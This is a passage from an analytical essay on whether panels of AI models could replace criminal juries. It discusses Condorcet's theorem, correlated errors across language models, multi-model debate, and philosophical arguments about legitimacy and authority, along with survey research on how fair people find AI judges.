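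A later version of the theorem, by the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, allows for misleading evidence. Adding jurors still helps on average, but even an enormous jury can't do better than its evidence. If the evidence points the wrong way in one trial out of ten, such a jury will get about one verdict in ten wrong. In those trials, having many jurors gives little advantage over using a program. Having many jurors helps with mistakes that only some of them make, such as mishearing a date or disliking the defendant's accent.

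Jurors also talk to each other, which makes their votes more alike but can make each juror better informed. If the eleven voters from the first example deliberated and, as a result, shared one judgement half of the time, each would have to improve from 70% to about 85% for the majority to stay at 92%. That is a big improvement, but perhaps not impossible. Hastie, Penrod and Pennington's mock jurors pooled their memories well, although remembering more facts doesn't guarantee a better verdict.

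### What unanimity changes

Condorcet's theorem is about majorities, but an American jury has to be unanimous to convict anyone of a serious crime. Requiring unanimity makes wrongful convictions much rarer and failures to convict the guilty much more common. The table shows what would happen if twelve independent jurors voted once, without discussion, and each had a 70% chance of being right whether the defendant was guilty or innocent.

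| Votes needed to convict | Chance of convicting a guilty defendant | Chance of convicting an innocent one |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 | 88% | 3.9% |
| 10 of 12 | 25% | 0.02% |
| 12 of 12 | 1.4% | 0.00005% |
| Any of these, with 12 copies of one program | 70% | 30% |

The independent jurors in the third row would fail to agree in almost 99% of trials, but only about 9% of the real juries in Eisenberg and colleagues' study hung. Shared evidence and discussion must account for most of the agreement in real juries.

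The last row matters more for machine verdicts. A unanimity rule protects an innocent defendant only if at least one juror doesn't share the others' mistake. Twelve copies of a program never disagree, so the rule does nothing. If twelve jurors shared one judgement half of the time, they would convict about 15% of innocent defendants even under a unanimity rule, and nearly all of those convictions would come from the cases where they shared a judgement. A court that replaced its jury with one program would lose whatever protection the jurors' disagreements provide, and would have to compensate by requiring stronger proof for a conviction.

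### Estlund's doubts about the theorem

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2009) rejects Condorcet's theorem as an explanation of why people should obey a majority. According to the theorem, a large group of decent judges is nearly always right, but Estlund's own theory requires much less accuracy than that. He writes about democratic votes but uses the jury trial as his model of how an institution gets its authority.

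One of his objections is that political choices often have more than two options. Voters may choose well between the final two, but both could be worse than an option that somebody dropped earlier. Juries mostly avoid this problem because they can only find a defendant "guilty" or "not guilty" of each charge, but a prosecutor still chooses the charges.

He also points out that voters have to be clearly better than chance, and that we have no easy way of knowing whether they are. He overstates the theorem's effect when he writes that if 1,000 people each have a 51% chance of being right, the majority is almost certain to be right. The majority's chance is actually about 73%. For eleven people it is only 53%, so a group the size of a jury gains very little unless its members already judge well.

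Finally, Estlund doubts that people are always better than a coin flip. People have systematic views, and if most people in a society are racist or sexist, their votes on matters of race or sex may be wrong more often than right. The theorem then implies that a larger group is more likely to be wrong. This is his best objection to using the theorem for juries. A jury, or a program, could be accurate overall and still be worse than chance for, say, Black defendants with white accusers.

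### One program in every court

A government that bought a verdict program would probably use it in every court. Computer scientists call this *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with farms that grow a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even when nothing goes dramatically wrong. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a more accurate algorithm that its competitor can also use. The firms then choose in a random order, each taking the highest applicant left on its list. Under fairly natural conditions, there is always some algorithm that both firms would rationally choose even though they would hire better people overall without it.

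This happens because the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice, from a list with the same mistakes. An independent ranking would have assessed the remaining applicants afresh. The loss can be small (about 4% in one of their examples), and it disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than the firms' own rankings. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which calculates a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market, concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

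The theorem doesn't directly apply to criminal trials, because courts don't compete for defendants. If a program is right in 90% of cases and juries are right in 87%, using the program everywhere will get more verdicts right, however similar its mistakes are. But a court that retries a case is in much the same position as the second firm. After a hung jury or a successful appeal, twelve new jurors consider the evidence, whereas the same program would probably give the same verdict again.

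The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman have a different worry, that monoculture harms the same people over and over. They argue that an employer who rejects someone for a silly reason, such as not wearing purple shoelaces, usually doesn't wrong that person, because employers have no general duty to applicants to pursue their own goals efficiently. But if every employer uses an algorithm with the same silly rule, some people can't get a job anywhere. Creel and Hellman think shutting someone out of such an important part of life needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule can't provide.

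They argue that breaking up a monopoly might not solve the problem, because competing companies often train their algorithms on the same data. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found some support for this in a simulated job market. Each of 20 employers ranked the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used an LLM picked at random from a group of 20, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job.

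The first part of Creel and Hellman's argument doesn't apply to courts. A defendant has a right to a verdict based on the evidence, so even one arbitrary conviction wrongs him. Most defendants also face only one trial, whereas a rejected job applicant can try other employers. But their point about repetition still matters. Suppose a program gives too little weight to alibis from relatives. A jury with the same prejudice might wrongly convict one man whose only alibi witness was his mother, but the program would make the same mistake with every similar defendant in the country.

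Creel and Hellman propose choosing at random between several algorithms that are about equally accurate, so that no single person loses every time. A verdict that depended on a random choice of program would look unfair, although defendants already depend on the random choice of jurors. A court could make better use of the same programs by running all of them. If equally reliable programs disagree about whether a man is guilty, that seems like a good reason to doubt his guilt.

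### Finding a repeated mistake

Defenders of machine verdicts can reply that a repeated mistake is easier to find and correct. An auditor who suspected a problem with alibis could change the witness from a mother to a neighbour in thousands of case files and count how many verdicts changed. Nobody can do this with past juries, because their mistakes are scattered over thousands of trials and juries don't give reasons.

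Courts can also repeat a mistake for decades without software, as the English courts did in joint enterprise cases before *Jogee*. If a program had decided those cases, and the courts had kept the program and the case files, they could have rerun each case under the correct law.

This is a good reply, but it depends on somebody suspecting the mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that the harm from monoculture may be hard to notice if it continues at a low level without a sudden failure. If every court used the program, there would also be no other verdicts to compare with its own. Kalven and Zeisel could study disagreement between judges and juries only because there were two decision-makers. A court system could keep a comparison by randomly sending some cases to juries. It would also need to be willing to reopen old convictions, which a government might resist if there were thousands of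 them.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using models from several developers would help if the models made different mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested this with the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on another. For questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they checked how often the two had picked the same wrong answer. On the first leaderboard this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On the second it happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

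Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. If that trend continues, developers could improve their models without making a panel of them much more diverse. One pair from two companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

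Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found even more agreement on legal questions. They gave 15 models 305 questions about Colombian law, each with four possible answers. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, but a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

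In Manrique and colleagues' study, a majority vote of 15 models beat 11 of them and their average score of about 75%, so the conclusion that majority voting doesn't help is too strong. Still, the vote fell short of the roughly 98% that 15 independent voters with that average score would have reached. Some of the models were also much weaker than others (the worst scored 57.7%), and weak voters can lower a good group's score. The study therefore doesn't show how a panel of only the best models would do.

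Both studies count how often models choose the same wrong answer. That measure is no use for verdicts, which have only one possible wrong answer. A court needs to know whether the models go wrong in the same cases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. A correlation of 0 would mean the errors were unrelated, and 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training hardly changed the result.

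A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With the study's average correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and twelve are worth only 1.3. For human forecasters, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, twelve people are worth about 3.8. But the human figures come from other research, and jurors who have sat through the same trial are probably more alike than ordinary forecasters. Some of the models' shared error may also come from surprising events that hardly anyone could have predicted.

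### Do models correct each other?

Having models debate before they vote could help if those with wrong answers usually switched to the right one. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes an early experiment by Du and colleagues in which debate improved models' reasoning and factual accuracy. It also describes later work by Choi and colleagues, who found no significant difference between debating and answering separately when they combined the answers in the same way.

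Debate between language models usually preserves a correct majority but corrects a wrong one much less often. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that when most of the models started with the right answer to a logic problem, members of that majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. When the majority started out wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer in 34% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in only 3.6%.

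Debate can also lead models to abandon the right answer. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges, three copies of Qwen3-4B with different amounts of randomness scored 87.0% after a debate, slightly worse than the 87.8% the model scored alone. When the copies disagreed at the start, the one with the right answer abandoned it in 35% to 40% of cases. The best panel of different models scored 84.5%, because the weaker members sometimes led the strongest to a wrong answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that telling models to aim for a reward for correct answers didn't significantly reduce changes from right to wrong, and often increased them.

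In the newest of these experiments, *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of three models debated for several rounds but did only slightly better than a majority vote taken before the debate. Debate most consistently made the models agree more on their wrong answers, and after repeated discussion they had little independence left.

None of these experiments used a trial, and some of the models were very small, so the best current models might do better when debating a witness's honesty. But their debate may still help less than a jury's deliberation, because jurors forget different things and can remind each other, while models that have all read the complete transcript have fewer missing facts to share.

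### A panel from several developers

The three models in the North Carolina mock trial each came from a different developer. Their final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because discussion can produce agreement whether or not the verdict is right. Their first answers may be more useful, because they differed, and that disagreement is a reason to doubt the verdict. A court using such a panel should therefore record each model's verdict before showing it the others' arguments.

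It could also require all of them to vote for conviction, but shared mistakes would weaken this safeguard. Suppose two models each convict 10% of innocent defendants. If their mistakes were independent, both would convict the same innocent person only 1% of the time. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.77, like the forecasting errors, the figure would be

0.1² + 0.77 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.079,

or about 8%. The second model would save only about two innocent people in every hundred, and the panel would also acquit more of the guilty.

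A panel from several developers is probably still better than copies of one model, as long as its members are similarly accurate. But a court can't tell how different the models are from their developers' names. It would have to test them together on cases where the truth is known, and choose the combination whose mistakes overlap least. It couldn't save money by having one model mark another's verdicts. When Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers, the markers overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake.

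## Does a more accurate decision-maker have a better claim to decide?

Suppose a court tests panels of AI models and finds one that convicts fewer innocent people and acquits fewer guilty people than juries do. Some people would say the court now has to use it, while others would say the panel has no more right to convict anyone than a stranger with good judgement has.

### The better decision argument

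Many governments already support some protection for people against automated decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it seriously affects them, but it doesn't cover criminal investigations. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a risk score cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, Canada, China and the United States are among those that have endorsed a right to have a human review important automated decisions and make the final decision.

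In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) concludes that nothing justifies such a right in general. He considers four possible justifications: humans might be more accurate; people might need to take part in decisions about them and hear the reasons; machines might reason badly or fail to treat people as individuals; and automation might harm people outside the case. Where these worries are sound, he thinks the usual remedy is a better machine. He therefore proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that respects due process, privacy and equality.

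Cary Coglianese, another law professor, defends this conclusion in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some decisions are better than others, and we can tell which.
2. The state owes people the best decision it can provide, but it doesn't owe them a human decision-maker.
3. Machines sometimes decide better than people do.
4. In those cases, the state should let the machine decide.

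Insisting on human decisions can do harm. Huq reports that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to pressure from residents and stopped using a program that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The people who took over the job found far fewer.

Huq also doubts that people always get more respect from a human. An overworked official may dislike the person in front of her, and it can be humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine one's faults. Coglianese adds that eBay customers who use its automated system for settling disputes are more likely to come back than customers who never have a dispute. The argument is plausible for refunds and welfare claims, but less so for a jury trial, where twelve people may listen to the case for days and the defendant may go to prison.

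Huq doesn't propose replacing juries. He thinks machines suit decisions that officials make in large numbers and that leave enough data to learn from, such as those about bail and welfare. In his view, this excludes many of the questions courts now settle at trial. He also points out that the Sixth Amendment, which guarantees Americans a jury in criminal trials, already limits how far judges can take over the jury's fact-finding. It would be odd if the amendment let a machine do so. Anyone who uses his argument to support machine verdicts therefore has to show separately that a machine is better at deciding guilt.

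### How would we know that a verdict is better?

*The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* (Winter, 2022) argues that AI only has to be better than human judges, not perfect, to play a major role in courts, and that we may have a duty to adopt it if it is. Its best evidence is a bail program that Kleinberg and colleagues trained on data about 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and tested on more than 100,000 other cases. In their simulations, courts that followed the program could have reduced missed court dates and re-arrests by 14.4% to 24.7% while jailing as many people as before, or jailed 18.5% to 41.9% fewer people without any increase in crime. The program could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

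Bail is a good subject for such a test because researchers can see whether released defendants turn up in court, though nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Verdicts are much harder to check because usually nothing after a trial reveals whether the defendant was guilty. The bail results show that a program can predict better than judges, but they give very little evidence about whether one could work out what happened better than jurors can.

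Given the New York results, policymakers also have to choose between less crime and fewer people in jail. Winter sees this as an advantage because the program makes the choice visible, but the program alone can't determine which policy is better. Similarly, if a machine acquitted fewer guilty people than a jury does but convicted more innocent ones, its results alone couldn't show whether it was better. The better decision argument is strongest for a machine that makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, because hardly anyone could deny that its verdicts were better overall.

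### A perfectly predictable judge

Some writers judge decisions by standards other than accuracy. Kieffaber argues in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* that textualists in particular should welcome a machine judge. Textualists believe judges should follow the ordinary meaning of a statute's words rather than what legislators may have intended.

Kieffaber imagines a new country in 2030 where people write the laws and a state-run LLM called Judge.AI applies them. He tells readers to "assume it works" rather than question the technology. A citizen can ask Judge.AI whether something she wants to do is legal, and it will give the same answer if the state later prosecutes her for doing it. Kieffaber argues that textualists ultimately care only about predictability, and that Judge.AI would be more predictable than any human court. He concludes that a textualist who rejects it must be relying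 on moral views that textualism excludes.

Many textualists would reject Kieffaber's claim that they care only about predictability. Some say they follow the text because elected representatives voted for it, a reason Kieffaber has to treat as secondary. A textualist who takes this reason seriously could want to know who controls Judge.AI, however predictable it is.

The bigger problem for machine verdicts is that Judge.AI, like GPT-5 in Posner and Saran's experiment, only applies the law to facts that somebody gives it. A citizen who consults it before she acts describes her own plan, but at her trial a witness may contradict her account, so Kieffaber's argument supports replacing judges but not juries.

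### Why a mistaken verdict can bind

With *epistemic proceduralism*, Estlund tries to explain how a court's mistaken verdicts can still be binding. If only correct verdicts were binding, Estlund argues, a jailer who was sure a prisoner was innocent should open the cell, and neighbours who were sure a jury had acquitted a guilty man could punish him themselves. Most people think both would be acting wrongly if the trial was proper. The verdict's authority must therefore come from how the court reached it.

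But fairness alone doesn't give a verdict authority. Tossing a coin gives both sides an equal chance and is much cheaper than a trial, yet nobody thinks a jailer should respect the result. Estlund thinks the difference is that evidence, cross-examination and deliberation make a jury more likely to convict the guilty than the innocent. If jurors made little effort to reach the right verdict, the jury would lose this advantage and therefore its authority.

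He adds that people with any *qualified* point of view must be able to accept that the procedure has this tendency. A point of view can be mistaken and still be qualified, but not if it is crazy or vicious, for example. So a white supremacist who refuses to let Black jurors judge him has no valid objection to the jury.

Estlund, in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, contrasts this theory with two rivals. A *correctness theory* makes a decision binding only if it is right, and *fair proceduralism* makes it binding because the procedure was fair, whatever the result. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, describes a further possibility, *instrumentalism*, which judges a procedure by how well its results serve aims such as reducing crime. The views have different implications for machine verdicts:

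| View | Does a mistaken verdict bind? | What would a machine need? |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness theory | No | The right verdict in this case |
| Instrumentalism | Yes, if the procedure gets good results overall | Better results than a jury |
| Pure proceduralism | Yes, if the procedure was fair | Fair treatment of both sides, however accurate it is |
| Epistemic proceduralism | Yes, within limits | A tendency to be right that all qualified points of view can accept |

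Danaher thinks that judging a court only by its results, or only by its procedure, has odd consequences. The first would allow a court to treat witnesses cruelly as long as this made its verdicts more accurate, and the second would allow it to keep a respectful procedure that clearly led to terrible decisions. He prefers a mixture, and Huq's proposal is arguably one too, since it counts due process as part of a better decision.

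Estlund still has to explain how a jury can have authority over people who never agreed to it. He argues that people can be bound as if they had consented when it would have been wrong to refuse. Suppose a country had no criminal courts and a group of people set up something like jury trials. Anyone who rejected the new courts would be acting wrongly, and their refusal shouldn't exempt them from the courts' authority. It is harder to argue that someone acts wrongly by rejecting a verdict machine in a country that already has juries. She wants to keep the existing courts, which would still punish crimes, and that seems wrong only if they are much worse than the machine.

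### How accurate must a court be?

In his general theory, Estlund asks only that a procedure be better than random. Monaghan (2022) objects in *The Limits of Instrumental Proceduralism* that this standard is far too weak. Nobody would accept convictions by a weighted coin that was right 50.01% of the time. Even much higher overall accuracy can be misleading. In a town where 80% of defendants are guilty, a court that convicted everyone would be right 80% of the time, but it wouldn't deserve obedience.

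Monaghan adds two conditions. One is that a verdict mustn't come from a *predictable failure*. He compares this to the Mercator projection, a common world map that stretches land far from the equator. The map is good enough to show that Germany is bigger than Belgium, but it makes Greenland look about as big as Africa. Similarly, a court can be reliable in most cases and still fail predictably in some, for instance when the jurors are prejudiced against the defendant.

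His other condition is that mistakes must be spread fairly evenly. Suppose a legal system is right 90% of the time, but members of one minority suffer nearly all the mistakes. They can reasonably ask why they should obey a system that doesn't work for them.

On this view, some jury verdicts have no authority. Examples may include the verdicts of the Florida juries drawn from pools with no Black members, which convicted Black defendants more often than white ones. Estlund could accept much of this. When he discusses trials, he credits juries with "considerable" epistemic virtues, not just better-than-chance accuracy, and says their verdicts bind only within limits.

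Monaghan's conditions may be harder for a program to meet than for a jury, because researchers can test a program more thoroughly. If they find that it regularly misjudges one kind of alibi, its mistakes in those cases are predictable, and a court that keeps using it for them can't call the resulting convictions honest mistakes. But the court can send those cases to a jury or have the program fixed, and it rarely gets such a clear warning about jurors.

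### Does knowing better give anyone authority?

People sometimes argue that if getting the right answer matters, those who know best should be in charge. Danaher sets out the steps:

1. We should judge the legitimacy of a public decision-making procedure by whether it reaches the right outcomes.
2. Some people are better than others at knowing which outcomes are right.
3. Giving those people most or all of the power makes the right outcomes more likely, and so makes the procedure more likely to be legitimate.
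4. Power should therefore be in their hands.

Philosophers use the word *epistocracy* for a system in which the people who know better make the decisions. Danaher notes that these people don't have to be cleverer in general and may have an advantage in only one type of decision. The argument for epistocracy can therefore easily be applied to a program that is good at verdicts and nothing else. He uses the word *algocracy* for a system in which algorithms shape how people take part in decisions, and he thinks people may support it because they expect algorithms to make better decisions.

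Estlund accepts that some people know better than others but denies that this gives them authority. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and his reply to the expert is "what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that a patient needs an operation, but she normally can't operate without the patient's consent.

Estlund also points out that people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. Even if the pope knew God's will, a state couldn't justify coercing atheists by appealing to Catholic doctrine, because atheists can reasonably doubt that the pope knows it. In his earlier essay, Estlund says that citizens don't have to give up their own moral judgement just because they expect "this person or that thing" to be reliable. A verdict program would presumably count as such a thing, though he wasn't writing about computers.

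This objection may not work against a machine whose accuracy anyone can test. Whether a man broke into a shop is a question of fact, unlike whether the pope speaks for God. Suppose an independent body tested a program on thousands of cases in which the truth later came out. Defence lawyers could choose some of the cases, and critics could repeat the tests. If the program did well, doubting its accuracy would be as unreasonable as doubting a speed camera that has passed every inspection.

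If no qualified point of view could reject a machine that was more accurate than a jury, Estlund's own theory might require courts to use it. He wants the most accurate procedure among those that people can generally accept. He defends democracy against rule by experts because the experts aren't generally acceptable, not because democracy is always more accurate. Defenders of the jury can't easily reply that the machine's accuracy is uncertain, because nobody has measured the jury's accuracy well either.

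But we have good reasons to doubt that tests could settle whether people should defer to a program. No such test exists, and the cases in which the truth comes out, often because of DNA, aren't typical. People may also have sensible reasons to distrust the company or government that runs the program. More importantly, some verdicts depend on moral judgement as well as facts, such as whether a frightened man used reasonable force against a burglar. Researchers can't look up the right answer in these cases, so they can't score the program, and people can reasonably refuse to defer to it.

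Even undisputed expertise may not give someone the right to decide. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) gives the example of a friend who wastes money. You may be an excellent investor who would manage her money carefully and fairly, and she may even agree that you would do it better, but that doesn't entitle you to take over her bank account.

The example is less convincing for a trial. Your friend has a right to make her own financial decisions, but a defendant has no right to decide whether he is guilty. Somebody else has to decide, so it is reasonable to care a great deal about who would do it best. A machine that did well in public tests could have a strong claim to be chosen for factual questions, but someone with the right to choose would still have to appoint it.

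### Who may put a machine in charge?

The philosopher Seth Lazar distinguishes three questions about power: who holds it, how they use it, and what they use it for. Stone and Mittelstadt use this distinction to argue that legitimacy is about who holds power, whereas accuracy and fairness are about how people use it. A billionaire who bought a program for deciding verdicts, ran it on local suspects and locked up those it found guilty would be a kidnapper, even if the program were fairer and more accurate than the local court.

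Illegitimate power can sometimes be used rightly. Stone and Mittelstadt say that the apartheid government of South Africa had no legitimate claim to rule, but that preventing murder was a good enough reason for it to enforce the law against murder. Similarly, it might be right to keep a dangerous murderer in prison even if the machine that convicted him had no authority, but that would not excuse the system that put him there.

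They also separate legitimacy from public acceptance. Enron and Volkswagen had good reputations until people found out about their misconduct. The public could be wrong about a program that decides verdicts for similar reasons, especially because computers seem objective and people get used to systems they see every day. Public support for a machine would help courts, which need people's cooperation, but it wouldn't give the machine a right to decide.

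In practice, the people who design and run the machine would hold the power. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that when courts began using the risk program COMPAS, its developer took over some of the state's influence over pretrial detention. They consider three ways to make such power legitimate.

Consent is unlikely to work for criminal trials, because a defendant can't go to another court and may not understand the program. Another approach is *public reason*, which requires the state to justify its basic rules in terms no reasonable person would reject. Public reason may support broad principles like equal rights, but reasonable people will still disagree about details, such as how many wrongful acquittals a court should accept to avoid one wrongful conviction.

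Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about democratic authorisation. Parliaments let insurers set premiums but regulate discrimination and how much capital insurers must hold. A parliament could similarly authorise a verdict program, choose its standard of proof, and leave the technical work to experts. The United States would probably also need a constitutional amendment if Huq is right about the Sixth Amendment.

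This is a better answer to Estlund's question than accuracy alone. If citizens have roughly equal influence over parliament, they have some control over who runs the courts. But a majority could vote for a program whose mistakes mostly harm a minority. Democratic authorisation would then answer the question of who may decide, but would not meet Monaghan's condition that the mistakes be spread fairly.

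### Does a verdict need an explanation?

Many critics of machine decisions care less about who authorised the program than about whether anyone can understand it. Danaher separates two complaints that people often confuse: that organisations secretly collect and use our data, and that an algorithm may be too complicated for people to understand even when nothing is hidden. He thinks this opacity threatens legitimacy because people can't properly take part in a decision they don't understand. A human supervisor may not help much, since she will struggle to challenge a recommendation if she can't tell what it is based on. Danaher is pessimistic about both resisting such systems and adapting to them.

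One response would be to give courts a duty to avoid "black-box" systems, whose workings people can't understand. The argument is that defendants have a right to challenge their convictions and appeal courts have a duty to correct mistakes, which are both harder to do if nobody can tell how the program reached its verdict. On this argument, opacity is wrong only because it has these effects, so the duty is weaker wherever people have other ways to find and correct mistakes.

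Treating the duty as absolute could do harm. Suppose a black-box program convicted fewer innocent people than a simpler program that everyone understood. Using the simpler one would send more innocent people to prison, and a clear explanation would do little to console them.

Defenders of machines also reply that humans often give no reasons. Huq mentions police officers who stop people in the street and the US Supreme Court, which usually doesn't explain why it refuses to hear an appeal. He adds that a defendant without legal training may find the criminal justice system as baffling as an algorithm. Juries are a much better comparison than street stops or refused appeals, because they can send someone to prison for life without explaining why. A street stop is usually short, and a refused appeal leaves an earlier, often reasoned, decision in place.

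Defenders of juries can answer that the defendant hears reasons during the trial, even if the jury gives none for its verdict. She hears the lawyers' arguments and the judge's directions, and both the judge and an appeal court can step in if the evidence is too weak to convict. If she is convicted, she therefore knows the case against her and that a judge thought the evidence could support the verdict.

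This is true, but a court could keep all of these safeguards if a program replaced only the jury. The lawyers would make the same arguments and the judge could review the same evidence. The safeguards also catch only cases where the evidence was hopelessly weak, so they miss those where a jury misjudged a plausible witness. In the *Jogee* cases, they didn't show which route the jurors had taken.

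A jury's unexplained verdict still differs from a program's. Jurors are people, so lawyers have some idea of what might mislead them and can warn them about it. When an appeal court asks whether a reasonable jury could have convicted, it leaves questions of credibility to the jurors because it trusts them to have listened to the witnesses and thought about what they said. A program might have relied on something no lawyer would think to mention, such as a phrase in the transcript, though an auditor might discover this by rerunning the case without the phrase.

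The comparison with juries shows that not every verdict needs written reasons, but it doesn't show that courts should trust an opaque program as much as they trust jurors. Reruns like these would give a court a better reason to trust the program than any explanation the program wrote.

### When nobody is sure what "better" means

Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, argues that both sides of this debate overlook *normative uncertainty*, or uncertainty about what one ought to do. It can remain even when all the facts are clear. Someone might know exactly whom a runaway self-driving car will hit if it turns and whom if it goes straight, but not know which it should do. "Hercules" is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's name for an ideal judge.

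Some invented numbers illustrate her argument. A judge sitting without a jury thinks a defendant is 90% likely to be guilty. The judge is 60% confident that convicting an innocent person is 4 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and 40% confident that it is 20 times as bad. If it is 4 times as bad, the threshold for conviction is 4/5, or 80%, and the judge should convict. If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%, and the judge should acquit.

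She could follow the view she finds more likely and convict. But that would ignore how much worse things would be if she were wrong. If acquitting a guilty person costs 1 unit on either view, the expected costs are:

- Convict: 0.1 × (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 20) = 1.04
- Acquit: 0.9 × 1 = 0.90

Acquitting has the lower expected cost, so she acquits, even though she thinks the view that favours conviction is probably right.

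Cox uses this kind of uncertainty to argue against people who prefer human judges because humans can explain themselves. These critics want what she calls an *aligned* explanation, in which the stated reasons match the ones that produced the decision. But our judge would probably write that the evidence fell short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, without adding that it met that standard on the view she finds most plausible. Her explanation would be incomplete even though she was honest, knew her own mind and decided for good reasons. Judges could perhaps be more open about such doubts, but if Cox is right, their written opinions aren't the aligned explanations that critics demand from machines.

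She then uses the same point against the better decision argument. Its defenders assume that we know what "better" means, or that if we don't, we can pick a definition and build it into the machine. If a developer picks the more likely of the judge's two views, the machine will use a threshold of 80% and convict the defendant, without accounting for the 40% chance that the conviction is a serious wrong.

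Picking one view causes trouble even when two options are equally good on that view. If a defendant is exactly 80% likely to be guilty, convicting and acquitting him are equally bad in expectation on the developer's view, but convicting him is much worse on the other view. A judge who took both views seriously would acquit, while the machine could return either verdict. Philosophers say that this violates *dominance*, the principle that we shouldn't choose an option that is worse on one view and no better on any other.

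A developer could fix both problems by building the uncertainty into the program. With the judge's numbers, the average weight is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 20 = 10.4, which gives a threshold of about 91%, so the machine would acquit both defendants. Cox's objection is therefore stronger against a machine with a single fixed aim than against machines in general. But someone would still have to decide which moral views to include and how likely each is to be right. Courts would apply those numbers to every defendant, even in cases that would have made a human judge reconsider.

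## Would people accept a verdict from a machine?

Whichever moral views a court built into its program, it would still need people to accept the verdicts. Courts need witnesses to come forward, defendants to turn up and losing parties to pay what they owe. If people thought machine verdicts were unfair, they might become less willing to do these things.

### Why people obey courts

In *Why People Obey the Law*, which draws on interviews with Chicago residents, the psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people obey the law partly because they think it is fair, not just because they fear punishment. They judge fairness largely by the procedure. Litigants who think a court treated them fairly are more likely to accept its authority and its decision.

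*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reviews what makes a procedure seem fair. People like to tell their side of the story, partly because they hope to influence the result. Unless they think the hearing is a sham, they value this even when they have little influence, because being heard is a sign of respect. They also want reasons for the decision, especially if they lose, and find specific reasons more convincing than vague ones.

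This research is about perceived legitimacy. It can help predict whether a court system would be stable, but it can't settle whether the system has a moral right to impose its verdicts.

### John Smith goes to robot court

In two experiments, Chen and colleagues tested how fair people think AI judges are. 1,710 Americans, sampled to resemble the population, each read one of three stories in September 2020. Depending on the story, a man unsuccessfully sought a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, bail on a marijuana charge, or a short sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller had a heart attack during his robbery.

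The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to understand. At the algorithm's hearings, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. An easy decision followed a flowchart that anyone could check, and a hard one was too complex to describe in simple terms. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. These averages follow from the researchers' estimates:

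| Decision | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentence | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

The average gap was 0.47 points, and the differences between the three gaps could easily be due to chance. Surprisingly, people didn't clearly object more to an algorithm choosing a prison sentence than to one deciding about a camera. They even thought an algorithm deciding on bail was fairer than a human arbitrator deciding on a refund, perhaps because they distrust private arbitration.

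In March 2021 the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people, and the gap was 0.58 points.

| Bail procedure | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Hard to understand | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| Easy to understand | 4.94 | 4.32 |

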